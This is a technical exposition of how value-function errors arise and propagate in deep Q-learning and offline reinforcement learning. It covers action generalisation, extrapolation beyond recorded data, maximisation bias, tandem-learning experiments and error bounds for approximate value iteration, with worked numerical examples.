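A DQN has one output per action. The outputs share the hidden layers, but each has its own final weights, so it is not obvious that trying one action should improve the estimate for a similar one. Varga and colleagues note that a very wide network with several outputs behaves like several networks trained independently. In that limit, trying one action would leave the values of the others unchanged.

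Networks of ordinary size can generalise between actions. In *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*, Zhou, Asadi and colleagues (2022) gave an agent five identical copies of every action in three simple control tasks. They compared an ordinary DQN with an ideal version that was told which actions were copies and updated them together. The ideal version learned as fast as it did with the original actions. The ordinary DQN took at most twice as long, and no longer at all on a pendulum task. Without any generalisation, it should have taken about five times as long.

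The advantage shrinks as the number of actions grows. With 15 copies of each action on the pendulum, the ordinary DQN fell clearly behind the ideal version, and with 50 copies its final performance was also worse, while the ideal version was unaffected. Zhou and colleagues also tested six Atari games, either with five copies of each useful action or with all 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing new in that game. Both changes slowed learning substantially in most of the games.

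They infer generalisation from learning speed, which also depends on other things. They point out that the maximum of a larger number of noisy estimates tends to be further above the true maximum, so extra actions could slow learning even if generalisation between them stayed the same. The gap in learning speed is therefore only a rough measure of generalisation.

In another test, Zhou and colleagues added actions that each pick one of the original actions at random, and set the ideal version to treat all of these as alike. But one random action might push left at the same moment that another pushes right. On two of the three tasks, updating them together gave worse results than ordinary DQN. Spreading a correction between pairs that only look alike can therefore be worse than not spreading it.

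### Between the data and beyond them

Networks for continuous actions usually take the action as an input along with the state, so an update at one action also changes the values of nearby actions. The effect on a more distant unvisited action depends strongly on whether it lies between recorded actions or outside their range.

Along any straight line outwards from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes an exactly linear function of distance, whatever the training data. The input to each first-layer unit is a constant plus a multiple of the distance, so it changes sign at most once. Past the last of these changes, every unit in the layer stays either on or off, so the layer's outputs are linear in distance. The same reasoning then applies to each later layer. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that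 trained networks become linear a short distance outside the data and continue whatever trend they had at its edge.

Suppose the true value of applying torque a, between 0 and 1, is 4a(1 − a), which peaks at 1 for a torque of 0.5 and is 0 at full torque. The data contain only torques up to 0.4, where the value is 0.96 and rising with a slope of 0.8. If the network extrapolates in a straight line from there, it gives full torque a value of 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.44. That is higher than any true value, even though full torque is one of the worst actions available. The network may fit the recorded torques perfectly, so checking its error there would not reveal the problem.

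*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers trained value networks on four standard offline datasets, using only recorded actions in the targets, so any rise in predicted values outside the data came from fitting the network. They then found the action with the highest predicted value in each state and measured its size relative to the largest possible action.

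| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Ant robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Ant robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

In every case, the preferred actions were close to the limit of what the robot could do. This is more likely with more action dimensions, because an upward slope along any one of them is enough to move the maximum outwards.

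Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. The same paper includes a toy problem whose true values form a cone, rising in proportion to the distance from the centre, so they are linear along every line outward from the tip. But data near the centre are equally consistent with a cone that keeps rising and one that levels off just outside the region they cover.

Between recorded state-action pairs, data on both sides constrains a network's value estimates. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, trained value networks on a walk along a line, where the agent moves up to one unit per step and earns more the closer it is to one end. They removed different parts of the data and compared the errors. Errors were usually low within the convex hull of the data (the set of all weighted averages of recorded pairs) and just outside it, and larger further out.

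Li and colleagues also prove a bound for very wide networks. If an unvisited pair lies at distance d from the nearest recorded pair, the predicted values of the two pairs differ by at most a constant times (√(m d) + 2d), where m is the smaller of their distances from the origin. Inside the hull, d cannot exceed the hull's width, but outside it d can grow without limit. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) refines this by distinguishing three zones: the error is controllable inside the hull and within a fixed radius of it, but there is no bound far outside.

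The bound limits how much a prediction can differ from the prediction at its nearest recorded neighbour. It limits the error relative to the true value only if the true values also change slowly. If the data contain a hard left turn and a hard right turn around a tree, driving straight on lies between them, and the network may give it a similar value even though the car would hit the tree. A convex hull can also contain large gaps, where d is large and the bound is loose.

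Where the true values do change smoothly, filling in gaps can help a great deal. Li and colleagues edited a dataset of a simulated ant finding its way through a maze, deleting the data from two small areas on the route to the goal but leaving recorded paths close to both. Three leading offline methods, all designed to stay near the data or to value everything outside it pessimistically, failed on the edited dataset.

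## How wrong guesses are selected and passed on

Some of a network's values for unvisited pairs are too high and others are too low. Many of these errors would cancel if learning used the average value, but the greedy policy and the Q-learning target both use the largest, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

### Errors that average zero

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many failures of Q-learning to this effect. They modelled a state with n equally good actions, where the approximator adds to each action's value an independent error drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Each error has mean zero, so no single estimate is biased.

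Suppose there are ten actions, all truly worth 0, with errors between −1 and 1. The largest estimate is below some number x only if all ten are. For one estimate the probability is (1 + x)/2, so for all ten it is ((1 + x)/2)¹⁰. Averaging over this distribution gives

E[largest error] = (10 − 1)/(10 + 1) = 9/11 ≈ 0.82

So the maximum averages 0.82 when the correct answer is 0. With n actions, the average is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is ε/3 for two actions and approaches ε as the number of actions grows.

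Bootstrapping then makes the bias pile up. With a discount factor of 0.99, one update inflates the target by 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.81. The next update starts from values that are already too high and adds another 0.81. If every state has ten equally good actions and the errors are fresh each time, the bias B stops growing when

B = 0.99 × (B + 9/11)

which gives B = 81. Every true value in this problem is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bias would settle at about 7.4.

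The bias is usually smaller than this in real problems. If the best action beats every other by more than 2ε, no error can change which estimate is largest, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many moves lead to places of similar value, and small in games with few good moves. They also noted that a network's errors are generally not independent. An error that shifted all ten estimates by the same amount would average out, because taking the maximum would not select for positive errors.

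Even a uniform bias can mislead the agent, though. An agent finds a distant goal because values rise slightly with each step towards it, and the bias can be larger than that rise. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, for a path of 60 steps with five actions at each and a reward of 1 only at the goal, learning should fail once ε exceeds about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. Their best approximator failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the less successful ones often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1.

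### Why an unvisited action often wins

That model gives every action the same range of error. In practice, errors can vary far more where data are scarce, which makes unvisited actions more likely to be chosen (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021, *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose a state has one recorded action, worth 0, and the network has learned its value exactly. The other nine actions are unvisited and worth −0.5 each, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each unvisited action then has a one in four chance of an estimate above 0, so the greedy policy picks a worse action in 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%, of such states. The value used in the target averages 0.31 instead of 0. With 17 unvisited actions, as in an Atari state the agent has passed through once, the greedy policy picks a worse action 99% of the time.

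An actor network is drawn to overrated actions in the same way, often at the edge of the action range.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues use the term extrapolation error for the mistakes that enter a value function when its targets include pairs missing from the data or rare in it, and they list three causes.

- **Absent data.** If the data lack the pair that the target uses, its value depends on whatever the network learned from similar pairs, and it may be arbitrarily wrong.
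- **Model bias.** Where outcomes are random, a few samples give the wrong odds. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain three attempts and two of them paid 10, the estimate is 6.67 instead of 5.
- **Training mismatch.** A network fits common pairs more closely than rare ones, because each pair counts in proportion to its share of the data. If the new policy favours a pair with ten transitions out of a million, a bad fit there costs almost nothing in training.

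Giving rare pairs more weight can reduce the mismatch, but *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that no reweighting can recreate a pair missing from the data.

For a table, Fujimoto and colleagues derived the error exactly. Let e(s, a) be the true value of a pair under a policy π minus the value that the data imply, so a negative e is an overestimate. For a policy that picks one action per state,

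e(s, a) = Σ [p(s′) − p_B(s′)] × [r + γ Q_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′) e(s′, π(s′))

Both sums run over the possible next states s′. Here p(s′) is the true probability of reaching s′ from (s, a), p_B(s′) is its frequency in the data, r is the reward for that transition, and Q_B is the value function that the data imply.

The first sum is the error that arises at this state-action pair. It adds up, over all outcomes, the difference between the true and recorded probabilities multiplied by the outcome's estimated value. The second sum is the error carried over from the pairs that follow, weighted by their probabilities and discounted once.

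Suppose the policy takes action a, which the data contain, and then action b, which they lack. Action b actually ends the episode with a reward of 1, but its table entry started at 5. This is equivalent to having data in which b always ends the episode with a reward of 5, so the first sum at b has two terms. The real outcome has a true probability of 1 and a recorded frequency of 0, so it contributes 1. The imaginary outcome has a true probability of 0 and a recorded frequency of 1, so it contributes −5. The error at b is therefore −4.

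At a, the recorded outcome is correct, so the first sum is 0. The second sum is 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. The pair before a gets 0.9 × (−3.6) = −3.24, and so on back along the path. These earlier pairs may each have thousands of accurate transitions, and adding more would not help.

The formula has no term for training mismatch, because a table fits each entry separately. It also covers only the policy's own path, so a policy that never leads to b has no error from b. But the maximum tends to choose a policy that does lead there.

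*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens on a small grid. The goal was in the bottom-left corner, but the policy that gathered the data usually travelled to the bottom right. Ordinary Q-learning spread large errors from the rarely visited pairs to the well-visited ones.

### The same data, different results

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated one-legged hopping robot using DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected the data and a second trained on them offline, without acting in the simulation.

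| Experiment | Source of the data | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent did in a million training steps, with large random noise added to its actions | Poor performance, highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The experience of an agent training at the same time, with ordinary noise | Worse than the other agent in every trial, values diverged |
| Imitation | A million transitions from an agent that had already learned the task | Soon abandoned the expert's actions, values diverged rapidly |

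The final buffer contained a wide variety of actions, so a lack of variety is not a sufficient explanation. The imitation data, by contrast, contained good behaviour but almost nothing about the alternatives, so the offline agent had no evidence against those it overrated.

In the most telling experiment, the concurrent one, two agents with the same algorithm trained on the same data at the same time. The agent that chose the actions learned to hop, with stable value estimates, and the other failed. The data were good enough for the first agent because its own policy had produced them, so they covered the actions it preferred. The second agent started from different weights and came to prefer somewhat different actions, which the data covered less well. Fujimoto and colleagues responded with BCQ, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

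A larger dataset of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues trained another actor-critic method on varying numbers of expert transitions from a simulated running robot. Even with the most data, the agent's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were very large and positive.

### Tandem learning

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the concurrent experiment into a method for finding the cause. They modelled it on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision. In the tandem version, an active agent plays a game and learns from it, while a passive agent receives the same training batches in the same order. The agents differ only in their initial weights.

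Both agents used Double DQN, which reduces maximisation bias by choosing the best next action with one copy of the network and estimating that action's value with another. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the values of some state-action pairs, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

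Ostrovski and colleagues then tested three possible causes, which are bootstrapping, the data and the network.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping by giving the passive agent the active agent's targets, so that both networks trained on the same inputs and targets. The passive network no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but its scores improved only a little. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it.

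To test the role of the data, they ran a stricter version of the experiment, the forked tandem. They trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing. The copy continued training on the data from the original's play. Its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they removed the maximum from the target, and even when they replaced bootstrapping with regression on the returns that the frozen player actually received.

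The copy's values were accurate for the actions the player usually took, but not for those it rarely took. Updating the values of common actions also shifts the values of rare ones, and a fixed dataset contains little to correct those shifts. Once a rare action's value rises above the best action's, the greedy policy switches to it. That action can lead to a state unlike those in the data, where the values are even less reliable. This can happen without any error passing through a target.

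The other tests support this account. The passive agent did relatively better when the active one took more random actions, which put more alternatives into the data. It did no better when the game sometimes ignored a command and repeated the previous one, which adds randomness but no new actions. Extra training updates made the passive agent worse, so undertraining was not the problem. On simple control tasks, the performance gap between the two agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. The gap closed when the passive agent shared every layer except the last with the active agent.

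Ostrovski and colleagues blame the combination of a fixed dataset with thin coverage and a non-linear network that extrapolates wrongly from it. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on bootstrapping. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate bad choices of action from exploding values. Overrating a few actions is enough to ruin a game, while bootstrapping explains how values can grow absurdly large. Bootstrapping may also matter more on robots than in Atari, because an actor can search a continuous range of actions for the most overrated one.

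### The loop that makes values climb

Fakoor and colleagues describe the amplification as a vicious cycle. The maximum over next actions picks an unvisited action whose value is too high, and that value goes into the target for a visited pair. Training on this target raises the visited pair's value, and generalisation raises the unvisited action's value with it, so the next target is higher still.

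*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the cycle drives the value estimates to infinity. In state 1 the agent can either stop, for a reward of 1, or go on to state 2 and then state 3, for no reward. The data contain one step for each of these moves, including stopping, which is the best choice, but no action taken in state 3. Each of the two actions in state 1 has its own weight. States 2 and 3 share a weight w, much as A and B did in the one-weight model. Every action has value w in state 2 and a fixed multiple of w in state 3.

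With a multiple of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, let w start at 0.1 and the other weights at 0. The target for state 2 is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so the error is 0.8w, and each update multiplies w by 1.4. The value of going on in state 1 rises towards 0.9w, although it shares no weight with states 2 and 3. After nine updates it reaches 1.03 and passes the value of stopping, which is just under 1. The greedy policy now gives up a guaranteed reward and receives nothing, and the values keep growing.

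The outcome depends on how strongly the network links the two states. With a multiple of 1.05, the target would be 0.945w, and w would shrink towards 0, its correct value. One recorded step from state 3 would also be enough to make w shrink towards 0. If that step ended the episode with no reward, its target would be 0, and the two corrections together would multiply w by −0.6 at each update, so w would alternate in sign as it shrank.

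### When trying the action puts it right

An agent that can act would collect that missing step by itself. By the tenth update it would prefer to go on, walk into state 3 and find nothing there. Fujimoto et al., Gulcehre et al. and Fakoor et al. all make this point about online learning. By choosing the action with the maximum estimated value, the agent moves towards the pairs it overrates, where new data are most useful. Fujimoto et al. add that such errors can help by making the agent explore.

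There is good evidence for this. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent play as well and mixed its own experience into its training batches. Much of the gap disappeared when that experience made up 10% to 20% of each batch, and all of it disappeared at 50%.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on outcomes the model predicts. Offline agents generally did worse than active ones on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots. Letting an offline agent collect about 10% of its data itself largely restored its performance. An average of 5.67% had a similar effect when the agent collected data only if its model did much worse on its own episodes than on stored ones. These agents can go wrong through the learned model as well as through the values,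 but a performance gap remained even when the offline agents used the active agent's model.

Online correction has limits, however. It works only on overestimates, since an agent has no reason to try an action it underrates.

Correction can also be slow. The original DQN has a buffer of a million transitions and draws a batch of 32 after every fourth step. When the buffer is full, a new transition showing that an action is overrated has about a 1 in 31,000 chance of being in the next batch, and its first use comes 125,000 steps later on average. If the same situation comes up often, the agent repeats the mistake and the evidence accumulates quickly, but if it comes up rarely, the wrong value can enter thousands of targets before it is corrected. An error at a state that only an old policy visited may last even longer, as in Voelcker and colleagues' example of the two routes.

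*DisCor* (2020) further objects that even an agent that gathers its own data may not correct its errors. A new observation corrects a value only if the target is right, and the target's accuracy depends on the estimated values at the next state. Suppose an agent passes through a corridor's early squares on every attempt but seldom reaches the end. Most of its updates then train the early squares towards values that it has had little chance to check. In a network, those updates can also disturb values that were already correct.

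Corrections may not last. An agent stops taking an action once it learns the action is bad, and the evidence eventually drops out of the replay buffer. Later updates can then raise the action's estimated value again. Fujimoto and colleagues mention this forgetting as one reason extrapolation error can persist even with plenty of data.

Finally, the agent has to act on the same preferences that its targets use. Some agents instead choose actions by search, simulating several short sequences of actions with a learned model and taking the first step of a good one. Search is too slow to run for every target, so the targets use actions from a separate policy network. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that the search may never visit the low-reward regions that the policy network favours. The agent then never tests the overrated actions in its targets, even though it is learning online.

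Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They changed MR.Q, an agent that normally acts with its policy network, to act by search while its targets still used the policy network. With this change, its estimated values at the end of training were higher than the returns it actually earned in nearly every environment. On a standard set of simulated robots, its average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of the TD3 algorithm. Search raised the average on humanoid tasks that involve hands from 0.31 to 0.38. But on the 17 tasks they examined individually, it helped only the ant robot, which also had the smallest overestimates.

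## When errors stay bounded over iterations

Bootstrapping passes errors from one iteration to the next, but discounting shrinks them each time. If each iteration adds only a small error, the total stays below a fixed limit.

Fitted Q-iteration should replace the current function Qₖ with TQₖ, but the regression only comes close. Suppose the new function misses TQₖ by at most ε at every state-action pair, visited or not, and let e(k) be the largest gap between Qₖ and Q∗ at any pair. The operator T leaves Q∗ unchanged and multiplies the largest gap between two functions by at most γ, so TQₖ lies within γe(k) of Q∗. The regression adds at most ε to this:

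e(k+1) ≤ γ e(k) + ε

Applying the inequality k times gives

e(k) ≤ γᵏ e(0) + ε (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

The effect of the initial error shrinks to zero and the sum approaches ε/(1 − γ). In the limit, the largest error is therefore at most 10ε for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100ε for 0.99.

In the corridor from the first section, suppose every sweep sets each entry 0.1 above its target. Q(3, right) settles at 1.1, only 0.1 too high, because the exit ends the episode and no later error feeds into it. Q(2, right) settles at 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.09, which is 0.19 too high, and Q(1, right) at 1.081, which is 0.271 too high. In a much longer corridor, the error at the end farthest from the exit would approach the limit of 1.

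### From wrong values to wrong actions

Going right still has the highest value in every square when the errors are 0.1, but not when they are 0.12. Wandering in the corridor then seems to earn 0.12 per step forever, which is worth 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2, while the exit seems to be worth only 1.12. The greedy policy therefore never leaves the corridor and earns nothing. The values have stayed within their limit, but we need a separate argument to find out how much reward the agent can lose.

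Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, supplied one, sharpening an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas. Suppose an estimate Q is within e of Q∗ at every pair. Let z be the state where the greedy policy loses the most compared with the optimal policy, and call that loss L. Let a be the best action in z and b the greedy one. The agent prefers b, so Q(z, a) ≤ Q(z, b). Each estimate is off by at most e, which gives

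Q∗(z, a) − Q∗(z, b) ≤ 2e

Taking b once and then acting optimally would therefore cost at most 2e. The agent doesn't act optimally afterwards, but from the next state on it loses at most L, discounted by one step. So L ≤ 2e + γL, and

L ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

Singh and Yee point out that this is the loss of a policy that gives away about twice the approximation error at every step.

Many proofs work with state values V(s), the value of the best action in s, instead of Q. The agent then compares actions by looking one step ahead with a model, which discounts the errors once and makes the bound 2γe/(1 − γ). Putting in the limit e = ε/(1 − γ) gives the standard guarantee for approximate value iteration:

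loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

The bound on the loss is 180ε at a discount factor of 0.9 and 19,800ε at 0.99. The same steps with action values give 200ε and 20,000ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy's loss can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005.

Nobody can measure e directly, because that would require Q∗, but the largest gap δ between Q and TQ bounds it, since e ≤ δ/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee also warn that an agent with a small loss can still fail at its task. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal worth 1 that is 60 steps away adds only 0.0018 to the value of the starting state, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost no value.

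### Whether the bound is tight

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the error of value iteration can reach the squared factor of 1/(1 − γ) in its bound. Many researchers had thought this factor was an artefact of the proof.

Their example is an endless chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1 the agent can only stay, and its reward is 0. In every other state it can move down one state without penalty, or stay and receive a penalty. With ε = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 1.8 in state 2 and 3.42 in state 3, and it approaches 18 as the state number grows. The best policy moves down from every state above 1, so the optimal value of every state is 0.

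Value iteration starts from these correct values. In the first iteration, the errors are −1 at state 1 and +1 at state 2. In state 2, moving is then worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying is worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. Because the two actions tie, a greedy policy may stay in state 2 for ever, which loses 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18. In the second iteration, the errors are −1 at state 2 and +1 at state 3. Added to the discounted first errors, they bring the values of these states to −1.9 and +1.9. The actions now tie in state 3, where staying for ever loses 34.2. The tie moves up one state per iteration, and the loss is 158 after 20 iterations and approaches 180.

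Improving the bound therefore requires further assumptions about the errors. In this example, the errors fall in the worst possible place at every iteration, which we should not expect of an ordinary regression.

Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to reduce the loss with little extra computation. The agent runs the newest greedy policy for one step, then the one before it, and so on back through the list before starting again, instead of running only the newest. In state 3 of the chain, the newest policy stays once and takes a penalty of 3.42, and the older ones then take the agent down to state 1. If the agent cycles through all past policies, the guarantee improves to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε and 198ε at the two discount factors. With neural networks, this would mean storing a copy of the value function from every iteration.

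### Errors where the policy goes

All of this assumes a limit ε on the error at every pair. Training a network gives no such limit, because regression minimises the average squared error on the data. Suppose a dataset holds a million pairs, and the network is exactly right on all but one, where it is off by 100. The root-mean-square error is √(100²/1,000,000) = 0.1, but the largest error is 100. A small average error on the data also doesn't limit the error at pairs missing from it.

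An average can still be useful if taken over the right pairs. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an exact identity for evaluating a fixed policy π. Let Tπ be the Bellman operator for π, which uses the value of π's next action instead of the maximum over actions. The Bellman error of a function f at a pair is f − Tπf, the gap between f's value there and the target computed from f.

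Follow the policy for one episode and add up f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, a′) over all the steps, discounting each step as usual. The next-step value subtracted at one step reappears with the opposite sign at the step after, so all the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the value of f at the first pair minus the rewards the agent collected. On average, this gives

estimated return − true return = E[ f − Tπf ] / (1 − γ)

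where the average runs over dπ, the discounted share of its time that the policy spends at each pair.

Suppose f assigns the values 1, 1.2 and 0.8 to going right from squares 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor. The Bellman errors are 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08, then 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.48, then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Their discounted sum is −0.08 + 0.432 − 0.162 = 0.19. The true value of going right from square 1 is 0.81 and the estimate is 1, so the estimation error is also 0.19.

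Errors of opposite sign cancel in this identity, and errors at pairs the policy never visits have no effect. A value function can be very wrong about driving into a lake and still predict the return of a policy that stays on the road. But a policy that is greedy for f tends to choose actions whose values f overestimates, and these errors add up instead of cancelling.

### The price of thin coverage

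The identity depends on the average Bellman error over the pairs the policy visits, but training controls, at best, the error on pairs in the data. The concentrability coefficient C converts a bound on the error over the data into a bound on the error over the policy's visits. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the policy's share of time at a pair to that pair's share of the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 100. If the policy visits a pair that is not in the data, C is infinite.

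No pair counts more than C times as much for the policy as for the data, so the mean squared error on the policy's pairs is at most C times that on the data. Taking square roots gives

|estimated return − true return| ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × root-mean-square Bellman error on the data

With C = 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1 on the data, the estimated return could be wrong by as much as 10. Under the assumptions Jiang and Xie use, the error on the data falls in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded transitions, so C = 100 requires a hundred times as many transitions as C = 1 for the same guarantee.

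This takes little data compared with the main alternative, importance sampling, which avoids value functions and reweights whole recorded episodes by how likely the new policy was to produce them. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. To evaluate the policy "always take *a*" over 20 steps, importance sampling can use only the one episode in about a million (2²⁰) that contains *a* at every step. The concentrability coefficient is 2, because the policy always takes *a* and the data contain it half the time.

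The maximum ratio can also exaggerate the problem. If the ratio is 100 at one pair and close to 1 at the others, its root mean square over the data may be about 3.3, and the bound can use this value in place of √C = 10.

Coverage may be adequate even when C is infinite, if the value function has enough structure. In the one-weight model, B's feature is twice A's. If the Bellman error is also a multiple of the feature, the error at B is twice the error at A, and the squared error is four times as large. The effective coefficient is then 4, although B never occurs in the data. Jiang and Xie show that, for linear functions, the data need to cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses but need not contain the pairs themselves. This coverage is much harder to check for a network whose features change during training.

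### Targets the network cannot fit

Even with perfect coverage, the regression leaves an error if no setting of the weights matches the targets. How closely the network can represent Q∗ doesn't determine whether errors stay bounded over iterations, since in the best-known examples of divergence the function class contains the correct value function exactly.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, replaced this with a measure that they call the inherent Bellman error, or inherent Bellman residual. For a class F of functions that the approximator can represent, it is

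d(TF, F) = sup over g in F of ( inf over f in F of ‖f − Tg‖ )

For each function g in the class, some function f in the class best fits the targets Tg. The residual is the error of that fit for the worst choice of g. To keep it small, the class must be able to represent, at least approximately, every set of targets that could come up during training, not just Q∗.

In the earlier one-weight model, the estimated values are w for A and 2w for B. Suppose A leads to B, B ends the episode, and neither step gives a reward. The true values are 0, and w = 0 gives them exactly. But for any other w, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w and the target for B is 0. If A and B each make up half the data, the best fit sets the new weight to 0.36w, which misses the target for A by 1.44w and the target for B by 0.72w. These errors grow in proportion to |w|, so no single ε bounds them for every starting weight,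 and the residual is infinite.

Repeated fitting converges here because each round multiplies w by 0.36. An infinite residual removes the guarantee but does not mean that fitting will diverge. If only A is in the data, w grows without limit, as before, even though each new weight fits its target perfectly, leaving a residual of 0 on the data. The concentrability coefficient is infinite in this case because B is missing. The guarantee needs both the residual and the concentrability coefficient to be finite.

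When they are, Munos and Szepesvári proved that as the number of samples grows, the remaining error settles at a level controlled by the residual. But they make the strong assumption of a simulator that can sample any action from any state, and their algorithm tries every action in each state it draws. They found that reusing one set of samples for all iterations does no serious harm compared with drawing fresh ones each time, and can be more efficient when the discount factor is close to 1. Enlarging the network allows better fits but also adds functions whose targets the network must fit, so it does not always reduce the residual. Jiang and Xie note that a richer class can do worse than a smaller class it contains.

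### Which iterations matter most

Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, put average errors, coverage and repetition into one bound. Suppose value iteration runs for K iterations, and let ‖εₖ‖² be the mean squared error of iteration k over the data. Their theorem has a free parameter that shifts weight between the errors and the coverage term, and for one choice of it the theorem becomes

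average loss ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × [ √C × √(Σ αₖ² ‖εₖ‖²) + 2γᴷ Rmax/(1 − γ) ]

where αₖ = (1 − γ) γ^(K−k−1) / (1 − γ^(K+1))

The loss is an average over starting states, Rmax is the largest reward, and the last term is the error left from the initial guess after K iterations. C again measures coverage, but it averages the squared ratio of the policy's state probabilities to the data's, whereas older results used the largest ratio.

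The weights αₖ shrink by a factor of γ for every iteration that follows, because an early error is part of the function the next iteration starts from, and each later application of T multiplies its effect by at most γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error made 22 iterations before the end counts for a tenth as much as one made at the end. With 0.99, it takes about 229 iterations for an error to fade that far. The theorem takes the size of each εₖ as given, but an early error can make later targets harder to fit, which causes new errors with larger weights.

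Farahmand and colleagues tested this consequence on a chain of 100 states with two actions. They ran value iteration with a table, drawing new samples every 20 iterations and discarding the old ones. One schedule drew the same number each time, and the other drew few samples at first and more later. The growing schedule ended clearly closer to the true values, although the fixed schedule used about 0.1% more samples in total. This confirms that early errors fade in the simplest case, since a table has no generalisation that could bring them back.

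They used a chain of 1,000 states to show how much the measure of coverage matters. The data cover the chain uniformly, and the policy starts somewhere between states 400 and 600 and drifts towards state 1. As the policy gathers at that end, its largest ratio to the data rises towards the number of states, 1,000, while the root mean square of the ratio rises only towards the square root of that number, about 32. This comparison slightly overstates the new measure's advantage, because a bound like Jiang and Xie's uses the square root of the largest ratio, which is also about 32 here. The new measure is a real improvement in cases like the earlier one, where the policy visits a poorly covered pair only some of the time.

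Farahmand and colleagues acknowledge that these coefficients are difficult to compute in general. In practice, the bounds show which quantities matter but cannot be used to certify a particular trained network.

### Longer tasks

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, so every bound in this section gets worse as tasks get longer. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect in deep networks.

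One experiment trained two versions of DQN, without discounting, on a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. One version used ordinary one-step targets, and the other summed 64 recorded rewards before adding an estimate. With the 64-step targets, an estimate at the start of the longest lock depended on a chain of 64 other estimates instead of 4,096. The datasets covered both actions evenly in every state, so missing pairs can't explain the results.

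Both versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, as they did in the corridor. This matches the telescoping sum. If Bellman errors are all 0.01 with the same sign, they add up to about 41 over 4,096 steps but only 0.64 over 64 jumps. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

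The recursion implies the same. A target that sums n rewards multiplies the estimate that follows them by γⁿ, so if the recorded actions are the right ones, the error bound falls from ε/(1 − γ) to ε/(1 − γⁿ). With a discount factor of 0.99 and n = 64, it falls from 100ε to about 2.1ε.

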